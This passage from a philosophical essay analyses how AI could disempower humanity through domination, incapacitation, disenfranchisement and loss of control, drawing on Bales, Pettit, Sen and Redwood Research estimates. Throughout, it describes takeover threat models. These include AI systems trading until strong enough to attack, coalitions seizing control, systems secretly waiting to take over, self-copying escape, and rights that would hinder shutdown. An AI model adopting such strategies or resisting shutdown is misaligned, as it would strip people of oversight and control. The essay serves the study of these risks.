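Rights could also make things worse, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. They distinguish low-power AI systems, which people can reliably control, from high-power ones, which could overpower humanity with almost no losses and would gain nothing from trade. Rights make a difference only to the moderate-power systems between them, a range that roughly matches Bales's Goldilocks zone. Such a system might trade peacefully, use its wealth to become high-power, and attack once it could win easily. People who foresaw this would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give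 AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves freely, and would forbid them to invest in weapons or political influence. How well anyone could enforce these duties against a system that was becoming more capable than its regulators is an open question.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that AI systems with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people, because they could pursue their goals openly. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems ownership of the computing resources they need and of their own weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a system behaves). It adds that even superintelligent systems would have a reason to respect this arrangement, because it would protect them from one another. However, AI systems could protect one another under an agreement that left people out.

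A common worry is that rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous AI system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts balance conflicting human rights all the time and could do the same here. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without permanently harming it. People's ability to shut a system down is one of the main reasons it might want to control them, but it also makes attacking them risky. Salib and Goldstein think that even an off-switch that worked only some of the time could help deter an attack.

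### Trade can also be a form of power

Even if AI systems choose trade, they might still gain power over people, because trade can give one side control over the other. Bales notes that critics have said this about the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank), which the United States backs, and about China's Belt and Road Initiative, which finances infrastructure abroad. An AI system that supplied a country's medicines and ran its electricity grid could probably get a law changed there by hinting that it might withdraw these services, without threatening violence.

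Whether this would be domination depends on the same things as it did for the builders, above all on whether people could turn to someone else. A country with five competing suppliers could ignore the hint. Bales says that anyone who expects AI systems to disempower people through trade must explain why and how trade would do this, which is a more complicated argument than the one from force. That seems right, but the explanation might not be hard to find if AI systems became much better than people at producing what people need.

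This also limits what AI rights could achieve. Salib and Goldstein mainly aim to prevent catastrophic violence. A peaceful world in which AI systems had bought most of what matters might count as a success by that standard and still leave people dependent on owners they could not control. The AI systems would have become owners through the same property rights that give them a reason not to attack.

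### How domination relates to takeover

A successful takeover leads almost immediately to potential domination, which is best seen as part of the takeover. AI systems that controlled the economy and the armed forces could make people do things, and would be capable enough to escape any pressure to take human interests into account. The main exception is if AI systems bind themselves to institutions that people can really control. Bales thinks this is unlikely because he assumes the systems do not care about human flourishing.

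Takeover could lead to active domination, but would not always do so. The AI systems would also need a reason to rule people, and sufficiently capable systems might not have one. Force would have to serve them better than trade, unless trade itself gave them illegitimate power and they used it. Active domination could also lead to takeover, if a system that was not yet dominant gained control of some people and used their labour to acquire more power.

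Some writers argue that AI already dominates people without any takeover. Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that citizens of digital societies increasingly depend for their basic liberties on AI systems that nobody can hold to account, because regulation is ineffective. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that digital advertising and social media algorithms threaten republican freedom. In some warehouses, algorithms assign work, cut the hours of workers who fall behind and can even dismiss them, and the workers typically cannot contest this. Many republicans would say that the company using the algorithm dominates the workers, because they think only agents can dominate. Whether the company or the algorithm dominates them, the workers are in much the same position, but they at least have a human employer whom a court or a union could confront.

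## When would AI leave people unable to build decent lives?

AI systems might give people no orders but still leave them unable to live well, as a drought can ruin a farmer without giving anyone power over her. Bales calls this incapacitation. The power-to that people lose includes the capacity to get food and shelter, form relationships and find something meaningful to do.

The economist Amartya Sen gave a very similar list in a 1979 lecture. Sen (2005) recalled in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that the list included the ability to meet one's nutritional needs, the means to get clothing and shelter, and the power to take part in the social life of the community. The lecture was an early statement of the capability approach, which Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further. This approach judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, rather than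 by what they own or how satisfied they feel.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) distinguishes functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. When Gandhi fasted in protest against British rule, he was as hungry as a famine victim, but unlike the victim, he could have eaten. Incapacitation is a loss of capabilities, so the term applies to the famine victim but not to Gandhi.

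Resources alone do not give people capabilities. A bicycle helps someone get around only if she can ride it, her society lets women cycle, and the roads are decent. The capability literature calls these conditions conversion factors, because they determine how much a person can do with what she has. AI systems could therefore incapacitate people by taking their resources or by making those resources less useful.

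Sen and Nussbaum disagree about which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, affiliation and play, and argues that every government should guarantee its citizens a minimum of each. She holds that more of one cannot make up for too little of another, so well-fed people who could not form friendships would have lost something that food could not replace. Sen thinks that people should settle such lists by public discussion.

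### Rule that takes over daily life

AI systems could rule people without incapacitating them. A system that hired workers and restricted only a few dangerous technologies could otherwise leave people's lives alone, and Bales points out that the jobs might even help people build the lives they want.

Rule by an AI system becomes more harmful if the system's goals are broad in scope. Such a system might try to get as much work out of people as possible. To prevent even slight interference, it could, for example, ban private meetings in case someone used one to plan sabotage. People would then find it much harder to make friends or organise anything together.

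Long hours can do similar damage even if the pay is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent who could either take a job that feeds the family or stay at home to look after the children, but cannot do both. A decent life therefore depends on which activities people can combine, and an employer that takes up sixteen hours of every day rules out most of the combinations worth having.

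Bales adds that many systems with narrow goals could together have this effect, even if each used its power over people only in minor ways. If a hundred systems each required fifteen minutes of a person's time every day, together they would require 25 hours a day.

### Losing resources without having a ruler

Rule by AI is a threat only while AI systems are in the Goldilocks zone, where they can control people and still have some reason to. The motive for taking resources doesn't disappear as systems become more capable, because a system can have a use for land or electricity whether or not people are useful or dangerous to it. A system must be capable enough to take these resources, but one far beyond the Goldilocks zone might be the most dangerous, since nobody could stop it.

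*A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) shows how a new capability can turn trade into theft. Sona bought a car for $500 and offers it to Ravi for $600. The car is worth $900 to him, so if he buys it, he gains $300 and she gains $100. If Ravi gets a gun, he can demand the car for nothing, which gives him $900 and costs her $500. The law can restore the sale if the likely punishment makes the threat worth less than $300 to Ravi. An AI system that nobody could punish would be in the same position as Ravi with a gun and no police, and it would not need to threaten Sona if it could take the car while she slept.

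AI systems could also make the physical world less hospitable, as with the dam that left farmers downstream without water. In *Phenomena of Power*, Popitz (2017) treats the ability to make such changes as a distinct kind of power. He calls it the power of data constitution, where "data" means the given facts of a situation.

Conversion factors help explain why this can incapacitate people who have lost no property. Suppose AI systems built so many factories that smoke dimmed the sunlight over a farming region. A farmer there might still have her land, tractor and savings, and no AI system would have told her what to do. But her land would no longer grow enough food, and a court that looked only for stolen property would miss this harm.

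### Modest and insatiable goals

How many resources AI systems would take depends largely on how broad their goals are. Bales argues that if every system has modest goals, they will probably need only modest resources, and people will keep enough to live well. But a single system with an unbounded goal could use almost any amount of land, energy and raw material, so it would have a reason to seize nearly everything if it could. In 2024, Bales considered it an open empirical question whether AI systems would develop goals this broad.

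He makes one exception to the claim that modest systems are safe. A large enough number of AI systems outside human control could leave people without necessities even if each took only a little, just as a plague of locusts can strip a region of its vegetation.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a region can generate 10 gigawatts of electricity and has a million inhabitants, who need 2 gigawatts for their homes, farms and hospitals. Each AI system uses 1 kilowatt, which is one ten-millionth of the supply, and the systems get their electricity before people do. People run short once the number of systems exceeds

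(10 gigawatts − 2 gigawatts) ÷ 1 kilowatt = 8 million

or eight for every inhabitant. The first 8 million systems take nothing that people need, and the next 2 million take everything. If the number of systems doubled every year, it would go from 8 million to 10 million in about four months.

People would not run short of electricity if they could build power stations as fast as the systems multiplied, or if the systems could not keep taking electricity after people objected. But the example still shows why checking that each system is harmless on its own would not be enough. Parikh makes the same point about small effects in general, and mentions the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains a little from using a shared pasture and the whole community loses a lot.

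### Could AI systems want our atoms?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most extreme claim about insatiable systems. He wrote in 2008 that an AI would neither hate nor love people, but could use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

For this to happen, a system's goal must be so broad that even a few more kilograms of matter would be worth having. The system must also be able to take apart the living world without anyone stopping it, and gain more from doing so than it spends. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an indifferent system could harvest the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, even if the biosphere's were small by comparison, as long as it got more energy out of the biosphere than it used.

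The claim also depends on the system having no sufficient reason to spare people, which is harder to assess. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that sparing people would take few of the system's resources in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is very little for a system that can harvest stars. But the system would still have to prefer keeping people alive to everything else it could do with that power. Most people, for example, don't feed sugar to the nearest anthill, though they could easily afford to.

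Letting people live as they do now would take far more power than the 800 gigawatts their bodies use. Yudkowsky and Soares note that about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth. That is roughly 170 million gigawatts, or about 200,000 times as much. A system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up this light to keep the climate stable and wild plants growing. This is a tiny share of the Sun's output, but keeping people in closed habitats and bringing them food would take much less energy.

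Even a slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to spare them. Yudkowsky agrees in the *Transcript* of an interview with the podcast Bankless, but he thinks giving a system a little concern is as hard as giving it full concern. He compares it to building a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require writing all of Windows 11.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another, more hopeful LessWrong post, suggests that training on human writing, or partly successful attempts to give AI systems good values, might produce enough concern for humans. Humans would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took few resources and posed no risk, and AI systems might feel the same about us.

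The comparison with Windows seems too strong. Nobody gets part of an operating system by accident, but an AI that learns from human writing could pick up some concern for people without anyone designing it. That concern might still be for the wrong thing. The AI could care that humans exist, or that they are comfortable, but not whether they run their own lives, in which case keeping them in closed habitats would satisfy it.

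### Is a comfortable life enough?

Suppose AI systems give everyone good food, a pleasant home, excellent medical care and agreeable company. The systems decide where people live, whom they meet and how they spend their days, and nobody can change these decisions or leave. These people have what makes up a good life, but it is less obvious whether they have the power to build one.

Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, discusses a similar case in which an oil-rich ruler decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his fortune on his poor subjects. He brings in excellent teachers, subsidises helicopters for public use and flies seriously ill people to the best hospitals abroad. Pettit thinks that the subjects have good prospects of functioning well but lack the capability to do so, because their prospects depend on the ruler's favour. They might have to flatter him and his family to keep what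 they have.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed. He held that anything a person has counts as something she has access to, however she came to have it. He also accused Sen of having an "athletic" picture of people, in which they flourish only by choosing and striving. Cohen is right that people need not do everything themselves. A baby who gets milk from its mother is better off for it, and so is an adult whose doctor cures her.

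But Sen's view allows for help from others. For example, he says the police increase people's freedom by preventing street crime, even though the citizens don't do the work themselves. Pettit explains that a person has this kind of freedom if she gets what she prefers because she prefers it, so that she would have got something else if she had preferred that instead. By this test, an AI system would add to its owner's power if it built whatever house she asked for, but not if it ignored her requests and gave her a lovely house.

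People would still be disempowered if they came to like the life they had. Pettit points out that if liking one's situation were enough to make one free, a prisoner could become free just by learning to prefer prison. Sen found that people living in deprivation often lower their expectations to cope, so their contentment is poor evidence that they have real opportunities.

The disagreement affects how one would measure human power. Parikh represents a person's capabilities as a set C of ways she can change the world. If v(w) is how good world w is for her, the value of her capabilities is

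V = the highest v(f(w)) for any f in C

which is the value of the best situation she can reach. Now suppose one woman can choose among a hundred lives, the best of which is worth 10 to her. Another has a life worth 10 and can do nothing to change it. If we count staying put as an option, both have a V of 10, so the measure misses the difference between them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a different measure as an objective for AI systems, based on a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whatever she happens to want now. The second woman would do badly on it, because she can attain so few.

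Bales defines incapacitation as losing the capacity to construct a flourishing life. The comfortable people have lost most of that capacity, so they are incapacitated, though much less severely than people who are starving. Pettit's subjects are a harder case if the ruler lets them live as they like. Pettit would say they lack capability, but on that view anyone who depended on a master's goodwill for necessities would be incapacitated, however many choices the master allowed. It seems clearer to call the subjects dominated and to say they would become incapacitated if the ruler withdrew his support or started choosing their lives for them.

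### How incapacitation relates to takeover

Incapacitation is a possible result of takeover, but not part of it. AI systems could seize control of governments and armies and still leave people able to live well, because the systems needed few resources, cared slightly about people or found them useful as trading partners. People would be under potential domination, but their daily lives might hardly change. Incapacitation could also lead to takeover, since people who spend their days looking for food would find it hard to resist.

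AI could also leave people unable to build decent lives without ruling them. A system with unlimited demand for resources might take the world's farmland without regard for the farmers. If it had to overcome human resistance to get the land, this would be a takeover, even if the system never gave anyone an order. But many systems with modest demands could have the same effect without any of them trying to take power. Each might buy just a kilowatt of electricity, at a price that people whose wages had fallen could no longer afford.

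## When would humanity lose its say over civilisation?

People could have food, homes and friends, with no AI system giving them orders, and still have no part in deciding how civilisation develops. Bales calls this disenfranchisement. Humanity as a species loses whatever influence it would otherwise have over the decisions that shape civilisation, and AI systems play the key role instead. These decisions might include which technologies to develop, how to use the world's energy or whether to settle other planets.

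Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a whole, because most individuals have very little influence over civilisation to begin with. People eradicated smallpox by working through governments and health agencies, which no single person could have done. Bales therefore connects disenfranchisement with the loss of power-with, the ability to act together. He also treats disenfranchisement as a matter of degree, so humanity could lose only some of its say.

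### Does a human dictator disenfranchise humanity?

On Bales's definition, humanity keeps its say as long as humans play a central role in deciding how society develops, whether through democratic consultation or the whims of a single dictator. So a man who ruled the whole world would not disenfranchise humanity. He would still disempower nearly everyone, because the billions of people under his domination would have no more say than they would under AI systems.

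Suppose the dictator arranges for AI systems to govern after his death in pursuit of their own goals. Under this definition, humanity becomes disenfranchised when he dies, although nobody else had any say just before. This can look like a flaw, because it seems odd that so much should depend on whether one man is alive.

But it can matter a great deal whether the ruler is human. Works such as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* are about the direction of civilisation over very long periods, and a human ruler would probably want a world that humans can live in. He might also listen to other people or leave his power to them. He could still be dangerous. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on how people can affect the long-term future, points out that a society under a permanent dictator could be anything from the best possible to the worst possible, depending on what he wanted.

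The definition is better seen as incomplete than wrong. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control while another has lost it. Under the dictator, some human still shapes civilisation, but most humans don't. People who fear AI takeover mainly because ordinary citizens would lose their say have almost as much reason to fear a small group using AI to seize power.

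### How AI systems could take humanity's say

Bales describes three ways powerful AI systems could disenfranchise humanity. The most direct is to rule people and use that power to direct governments, laboratories and industries. Whether AI systems would do this depends largely on the scope of their goals. A system with broad goals would seek to devote civilisation's resources to those goals, but control of civilisation is of no use to a system with narrow ones.

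Bales allows for two exceptions. First, if seizing control of civilisation were easy enough, even systems with narrow goals might do it. A coalition of them could sign a binding contract to take control and use it to promote every member's goals, and signing might be the easiest way for each system to achieve its own goals. This would require AI systems to be very powerful and very good at coordinating. Second, many systems with narrow goals might together cause humanity to lose control of civilisation without any of them aiming to.

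AI systems could also take so many resources that people could no longer build a civilisation worth having, even while they still had the means to live decently. For example, 10 million survivors in scattered farming villages might have enough land to feed themselves and plenty of company. They might live well from day to day, but they could not run a space programme or build a microchip factory, and the AI systems around them could ignore whatever they decided. As with incapacitation, Bales thinks this is most likely if some systems have extremely broad goals.

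The remaining possibility is that humanity loses its say over civilisation, though people might lose nothing they now have. Humanity keeps most of Earth's resources, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth govern themselves and flourish, but they have no say in almost everything that happens in the wider civilisation.

### Why would AI systems leave Earth to humans?

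AI systems that took over might keep humans alive if, for example, they cared slightly about people. According to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, keeping humans alive would probably delay the systems' industrial expansion by less than a month. Preserving Earth as well would probably use less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually have.

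The post puts the chance that the systems would have at least this small concern at about 85%. It also gives a 20% chance that a small concern would not be enough. The systems might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed very costly, or be in an industrial race with one another that none could afford to slow down. They might also simply never get around to something that mattered so little to them. The chance that a small concern exists and is enough is then

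0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or roughly 70%. These are rough guesses, and one reader replied that the chance of the systems caring even a little was no more than 10–15%.

If AI systems cared only about human survival, they might keep people in closed habitats, or as computer programs made by scanning their brains, which by the post's estimate might use a trillionth of the systems' resources. For people to go on governing a planet, the systems would also have to care about human autonomy.

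The other reason might be fear. Suppose humans had extremely destructive weapons and a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of the weapons would survive an attack for humans to retaliate. Bales suggests that even purely self-interested AI systems might then leave Earth alone, because its resources would not be worth the risk.

This peace would probably not last. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model of war to conflict between humans and AI systems with broadly human capabilities. It argues that two common causes of war would be especially likely: poor information, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and the inability of either side to make believable promises when the balance of power may shift quickly. Both would weaken a human deterrent. People might not know whether their weapons still worked against systems that had improved since last year, and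 systems that expected to be able to disable the weapons soon would have little reason to keep an agreement.

People would also have different amounts of power in the two cases. If AI systems spared them out of concern, they would depend on the systems' goodwill, much as the subjects of Pettit's oil-rich ruler depend on his. With a working deterrent, people would have some power over the AI systems, at least enough to keep them off Earth. But people probably could not use that power to gain a say over the rest of the galaxy, because nobody would believe a threat to start a ruinous war over a distant star.

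### Have people who flourish on one planet lost power?

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts humanity as disempowered if it gets only a tiny fraction of the resources within reach, even if people's lives are as good as their share allows. The post estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. It argues that having so small a share would eventually limit what people could become. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so people who wanted to enhance their minds could never match the most powerful AI systems. In the very distant future, their civilisation would also have less to live on as energy and matter ran out.

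Bales leaves the answer somewhat open. He thinks it is hard to separate whether these people are disempowered from whether their situation is bad. Whether it is bad depends partly on whether the AI systems' civilisation is good, and partly on whether morality is insatiable, meaning that it always requires more resources if more are available.

*Beyond Existential Risk* shows how much can turn on the second point. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people, which most of us would probably consider close to the best possible future. One way to make sense of this intuition is to suppose that value has an upper limit. If W is the total wellbeing in a future, its value might be

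V = tanh(W)

where tanh is a function that rises steadily at first and then levels off towards 1. Suppose a flourishing Earth has a W of 2. Its value is then about 0.96, and the rest of the galaxy could add no more than 0.04. But if value is simply proportional to wellbeing, and the galaxy could hold a billion times as much wellbeing as Earth, then a flourishing Earth achieves only a billionth of what was possible.

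Still, people can lose power without losing much of value. The inhabitants of the common-sense utopia may live beyond Earth if they choose, while those in Bales's example could settle another star only if the AI systems let them. The people in Bales's example have no influence over most of civilisation, so they are largely disenfranchised by his definition, even if few of them would have wanted to leave.

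### How much say would humanity otherwise have?

Bales compares the influence people have with what they "would otherwise have", rather than with what they had before. Humanity could therefore lose influence over the rest of the galaxy, even though no human has ever had any, if it would otherwise have settled the stars. Similarly, an heir can lose an inheritance she never possessed.

Suppose two rival groups of AI systems are each about to take over, and one succeeds a day before the other would have. If it had failed, the other group would have ruled, so humans would have had no influence either way. Read literally, the definition implies that the takeover took no influence from humans. To avoid this, we should compare the takeover with a world in which no AI system takes over.

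Lee (2021), in *Are We Losing Control?*, thinks humans would not have control in such a world. Lee, an engineer who had written software for 40 years, came to see technology as the product of something like Darwinian evolution, in which engineers supply the mutations. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Every boat is copied from another, and badly made boats sink before anyone copies them, so one could say that the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did in the same way. He concludes that "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have", since he finds it absurd to think of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything.

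The objection succeeds against the view that humanity directly controls the course of civilisation. But Lee also says that people can nudge the process through incentives and penalties, and that even gentle nudges can change its course. AI systems could take this kind of influence away.

Chin and colleagues reply that control is a matter of degree. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever people do, but a shepherd with a sheepdog controls a flock without commanding each sheep. Humanity has no central authority, and its goals mostly emerge from billions of people and institutions interacting through culture and markets. Even so, they think humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat", and they cite agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol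 on greenhouse gases as goals it has set collectively.

That seems somewhat generous, since global emissions kept rising after countries signed the Kyoto Protocol. If control requires reliably achieving one's goals, humanity often lacks it. But disenfranchisement is a loss of influence, which is a weaker thing than control, and Dahl's measure of power gives a rough way to think about it. Suppose the world has a 40% chance of banning a certain weapon if most people push for a ban, and a 15% chance if they don't. On this matter, humanity's influence is

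0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25

Now suppose AI systems take over and ignore what people want, so the chance of a ban is 15% whether or not people want one. Humanity's influence falls from 0.25 to 0. Humanity never had full control over the matter, but it has lost all the influence it had.

The same calculation shows why the dictator is a difficult case. If he did as he liked, most people's influence would also fall to 0, while his own might be close to 1. Whether humanity has lost its influence then depends on whose wishes we include.

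### Disenfranchisement is not extinction

Disenfranchisement could lead to extinction. People who care whether humanity survives currently make many of the decisions that affect its survival. Bales points out that this protection would disappear if AI systems that didn't care made those decisions instead. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources. People who could no longer defend their share might eventually lose what they need to live.

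Extinction would normally disenfranchise humanity, since people who don't exist can't decide anything. Bales notes a possible exception, in which AI systems carry out a plan that humans left behind. Humanity would then, in a sense, still be directing civilisation.

But a species can survive without having any say. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a nearly worthless future, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas. Redwood Research guesses that humanity would have about a 25% chance of dying out within 300 years of an AI takeover. Roughly 15 percentage points of this come from industrial expansion, 5 from the takeover itself and 4 from AI systems that actively want to kill people. In the remaining cases, some humans would survive disempowered, though many people might have died.

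Writers often don't distinguish the two outcomes. In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung gives human extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put it above 10%. We can't tell from these answers how many respondents had in mind extinction and how many survival in a position like the pandas'.

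### Could people get their say back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, separates extinction from permanent human disempowerment. Under its definition, humanity is permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and has permanently lost any realistic means of restoring that influence. Bales's definition has only the first condition, so on his account humanity could be disenfranchised for ten years and then recover.

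The analysis uses a separate quantity for each of the two conditions. H, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much effective influence humans have at a given time. Q is the probability that humans avoid permanently losing their influence, given that a hazardous process involving AI has begun, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q.

H and Q can differ. Suppose people put AI systems in charge of the world for twenty years, under an arrangement that reliably returns control to humans at the end. During those years H would be low and Q high. Now suppose that people still make all the important decisions, but AI systems have secretly gained the ability to take over and are waiting for a convenient moment. H might be high, but Q would be low, so this case is more worrying than the first even though people are still making the decisions.

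The second condition also explains why handing work to AI systems need not disempower anyone. People can keep meaningful influence without supervising every action, as long as they can still challenge decisions, change objectives and revise the arrangements under which the systems operate.

The analysis treats irreversible collapse as a separate outcome, in which surviving humans permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. The scattered villages would probably count as collapse, although Bales classes them as disenfranchisement. The two outcomes can overlap, and the villagers might well suffer both. Like Bales's definition, the analysis leaves open how influence is divided among people, so it does not settle the dictator case either.

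### How disenfranchisement relates to takeover

When most writers on AI takeover say that humanity would lose power, they mean something like disenfranchisement. Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* ends with the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, which he treats as an existential catastrophe. He accepts that someone who expected the AI systems to create a good future might disagree.

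If takeover means that AI systems seize effectively all power, as Redwood Research uses the term, it includes disenfranchisement. A more limited takeover could also lead to disenfranchisement, and probably would if the systems had broadly scoped goals. But a system with a narrow goal, such as one that seized a few power stations to finish a calculation, might not interfere with what people did in the rest of the world.

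Disenfranchisement could also lead to takeover, since people who no longer made decisions about armies and electricity grids would find it hard to stop AI systems from seizing control of both. But it could also happen without a takeover. For example, if humans sold AI systems the rights to every planet except Earth, and the systems kept to the agreement, humanity would have given up its say over almost all of civilisation.

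## Can people lose power because they no longer understand or steer the world?

People could also lose power if AI made the world too complex for them to understand and shape, even if no one ruled them or took what they need. Bales calls this a form of disempowerment but sets it aside to concentrate on takeover. He also sets aside one possible cause, the combined effect of many AI systems with narrowly scoped goals, because modelling how such systems interact would need a separate paper.

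People can lose power-to when they lose understanding. A man who forgets the combination of his safe can still turn the dial to any number, but he can no longer reliably open the safe. He is as strong and as free as before, and nobody has gained power over him. Ignorance reduces people's power only if the knowledge would have helped them do something. Most people don't know how stars form, but this doesn't reduce their power, because knowing would not let them make a star.

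### Understanding AI, understanding the world, and changing it

The worry about complexity combines three problems that can occur separately. People might not understand AI systems, might not understand the world these systems help create, or might understand both but be unable to change anything.

Suppose banks use AI to decide which small businesses get loans. A bank's engineers may be unable to explain why the system refused a particular bakery. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to an output, because a model spreads what it has learned across billions or trillions of numbers. Economists could still understand the system's effects, for example by noticing that rural bakeries had stopped getting loans.

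Conversely, people can understand each AI system and still be unable to predict what the systems will do together. Chin and colleagues mention two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a single book cost more than $23 million, which made it impossible to sell. A program that sets a price by looking at a competitor's price can be very simple, but the interaction between the two programs drove the price up. An economy in which thousands of AI systems set prices, lend money and hire staff in response to one another might be unpredictable for the same reason.

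Even people who understand what is happening may be unable to change it, just as a tenant can understand an eviction notice and still have to move out. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines governments around 2049 in which elections still take place and representatives still approve policies, but AI systems that people cannot follow have already made the real decisions. Sahoo adds that explaining these systems would not be enough, because knowing how a system weighs considerations does not let anyone change the weights. The scenario is speculative and rests on simulations, with no evidence from an existing government.

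These problems need different remedies. Research that makes AI systems easier to interpret might help the bank's engineers, but it would not have helped the booksellers and would not help the tenant.

### Losing control of AI and losing control of outcomes

Writers on AI safety often call these worries "loss of control", which can mean that people lose control of either an AI system or the outcomes they care about.

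The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control scenarios as ones in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It concentrates on active loss of control, where AI systems undermine human oversight. It mostly leaves aside passive loss of control, where people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that their own control weakens.

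*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which loss of control occurs as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An erratic system with no goals could meet this definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which is about responding to emergencies, uses the narrower definition because that definition picks out the catastrophic cases. Its plans depend on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible", since a response team can help only in the first case.

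Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, without mentioning AI. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook will stay hungry, however good his harvest is. Similarly, people could tightly restrict every AI system and still fail to get the food, justice or company they want.

People can lose control of an AI system without losing control of other important things, and vice versa. If an AI system copied itself onto thousands of idle computers to search for prime numbers, and nobody could ever remove it, people would have permanently lost control of the system, but their harvests and elections would go on as before. If every AI system in a country did exactly what its user asked, but users asked for so many forged documents that nobody could trust a contract any more, people would have lost control of something important without losing control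 of any AI system.

Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that, by their own account, people lose control when they miss a train and governments lose control when they lose an election. They deal with this by asking who has lost control, and at what level. For example, the Titanic could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, so the crew could have lost control of four compartments without losing control of the ship. The iceberg ruptured five, and the ship sank. But with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York, which was the goal that mattered most to them.

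The narrower definition is more useful for planning emergency responses, since minor losses of control don't require one. But for judging whether people have lost power, it is better to start from outcomes. A runaway AI system disempowers people only if it stops them doing things they could otherwise have done. Chin and colleagues observe that writers often assume losing control of AI leads to losing control of the world, although it is not always clear how this would happen.

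Their definition does not count goals that would be met anyway, such as the sun rising. It also follows, though they do not say so, that if AI systems fed everyone regardless of what people wanted or did, people would have no more control over the food supply than over the sunrise, even though nobody went hungry. Pettit similarly holds that the subjects of a generous, oil-rich ruler live well but lack the power to live well.

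### Four conditions for control

Chin and colleagues argue that staying in control requires four things, and that AI can interfere with each of them.

People must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. AI can make this harder if it locks in old goals. Suppose a city buys an expensive AI system that runs its traffic lights to move cars as fast as possible. A few years later, the residents decide they would rather have quiet streets, but the system cannot pursue that goal and the city cannot afford to replace it. The city council still meets and votes, but it can no longer act on what the residents now want from their traffic system.

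People also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures the temperature, turns on the heating if the room is too cold, and then measures again. A government does something similar when it finds out what voters think of a policy and revises it. Chin and colleagues cite a report that AI simulations of public opinion, which some organisations now use in place of polls, have made the results less accurate. A government that relied on such simulations might choose the wrong policies even if it had good intentions and plenty of money.

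Understanding matters most when people decide what to do. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that a good regulator must have a model of whatever it regulates. Without one, it cannot predict what its actions will do. Hourly unemployment figures, for example, are of little help to a government that doesn't know what causes unemployment.

Chin and colleagues describe a condition they call requisite variety: people must have enough capacity to deal with the range of problems the world presents. A heating system that copes with a mild winter may fail in a blizzard. Their AI example is a court that receives AI-generated evidence. AI has made recordings easy to fake, but checking whether one is genuine still takes a lot of work. Suppose a court can check ten disputed recordings a week and receives a thousand. It must accept or ignore the rest without checking them, and either way it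 will decide some cases wrongly.

The court in this example has lost control of one of its main goals, but no AI system has gained any. The systems that made the recordings only did what their users asked. Honest people have lost something too, because a genuine recording no longer proves very much. This is another case in which humans lose power that nobody gains, as in Parsons's comparison of political power with a run on a bank.

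AI-generated evidence is a challenge for courts, but there is little sign so far that it has overwhelmed them. Scientific publishing has had more serious trouble. According to Chin and colleagues, mass-produced, low-quality papers have overwhelmed existing checks, and a major online archive of computer science research now considers survey articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review. This keeps out many bad surveys but also delays good ones.

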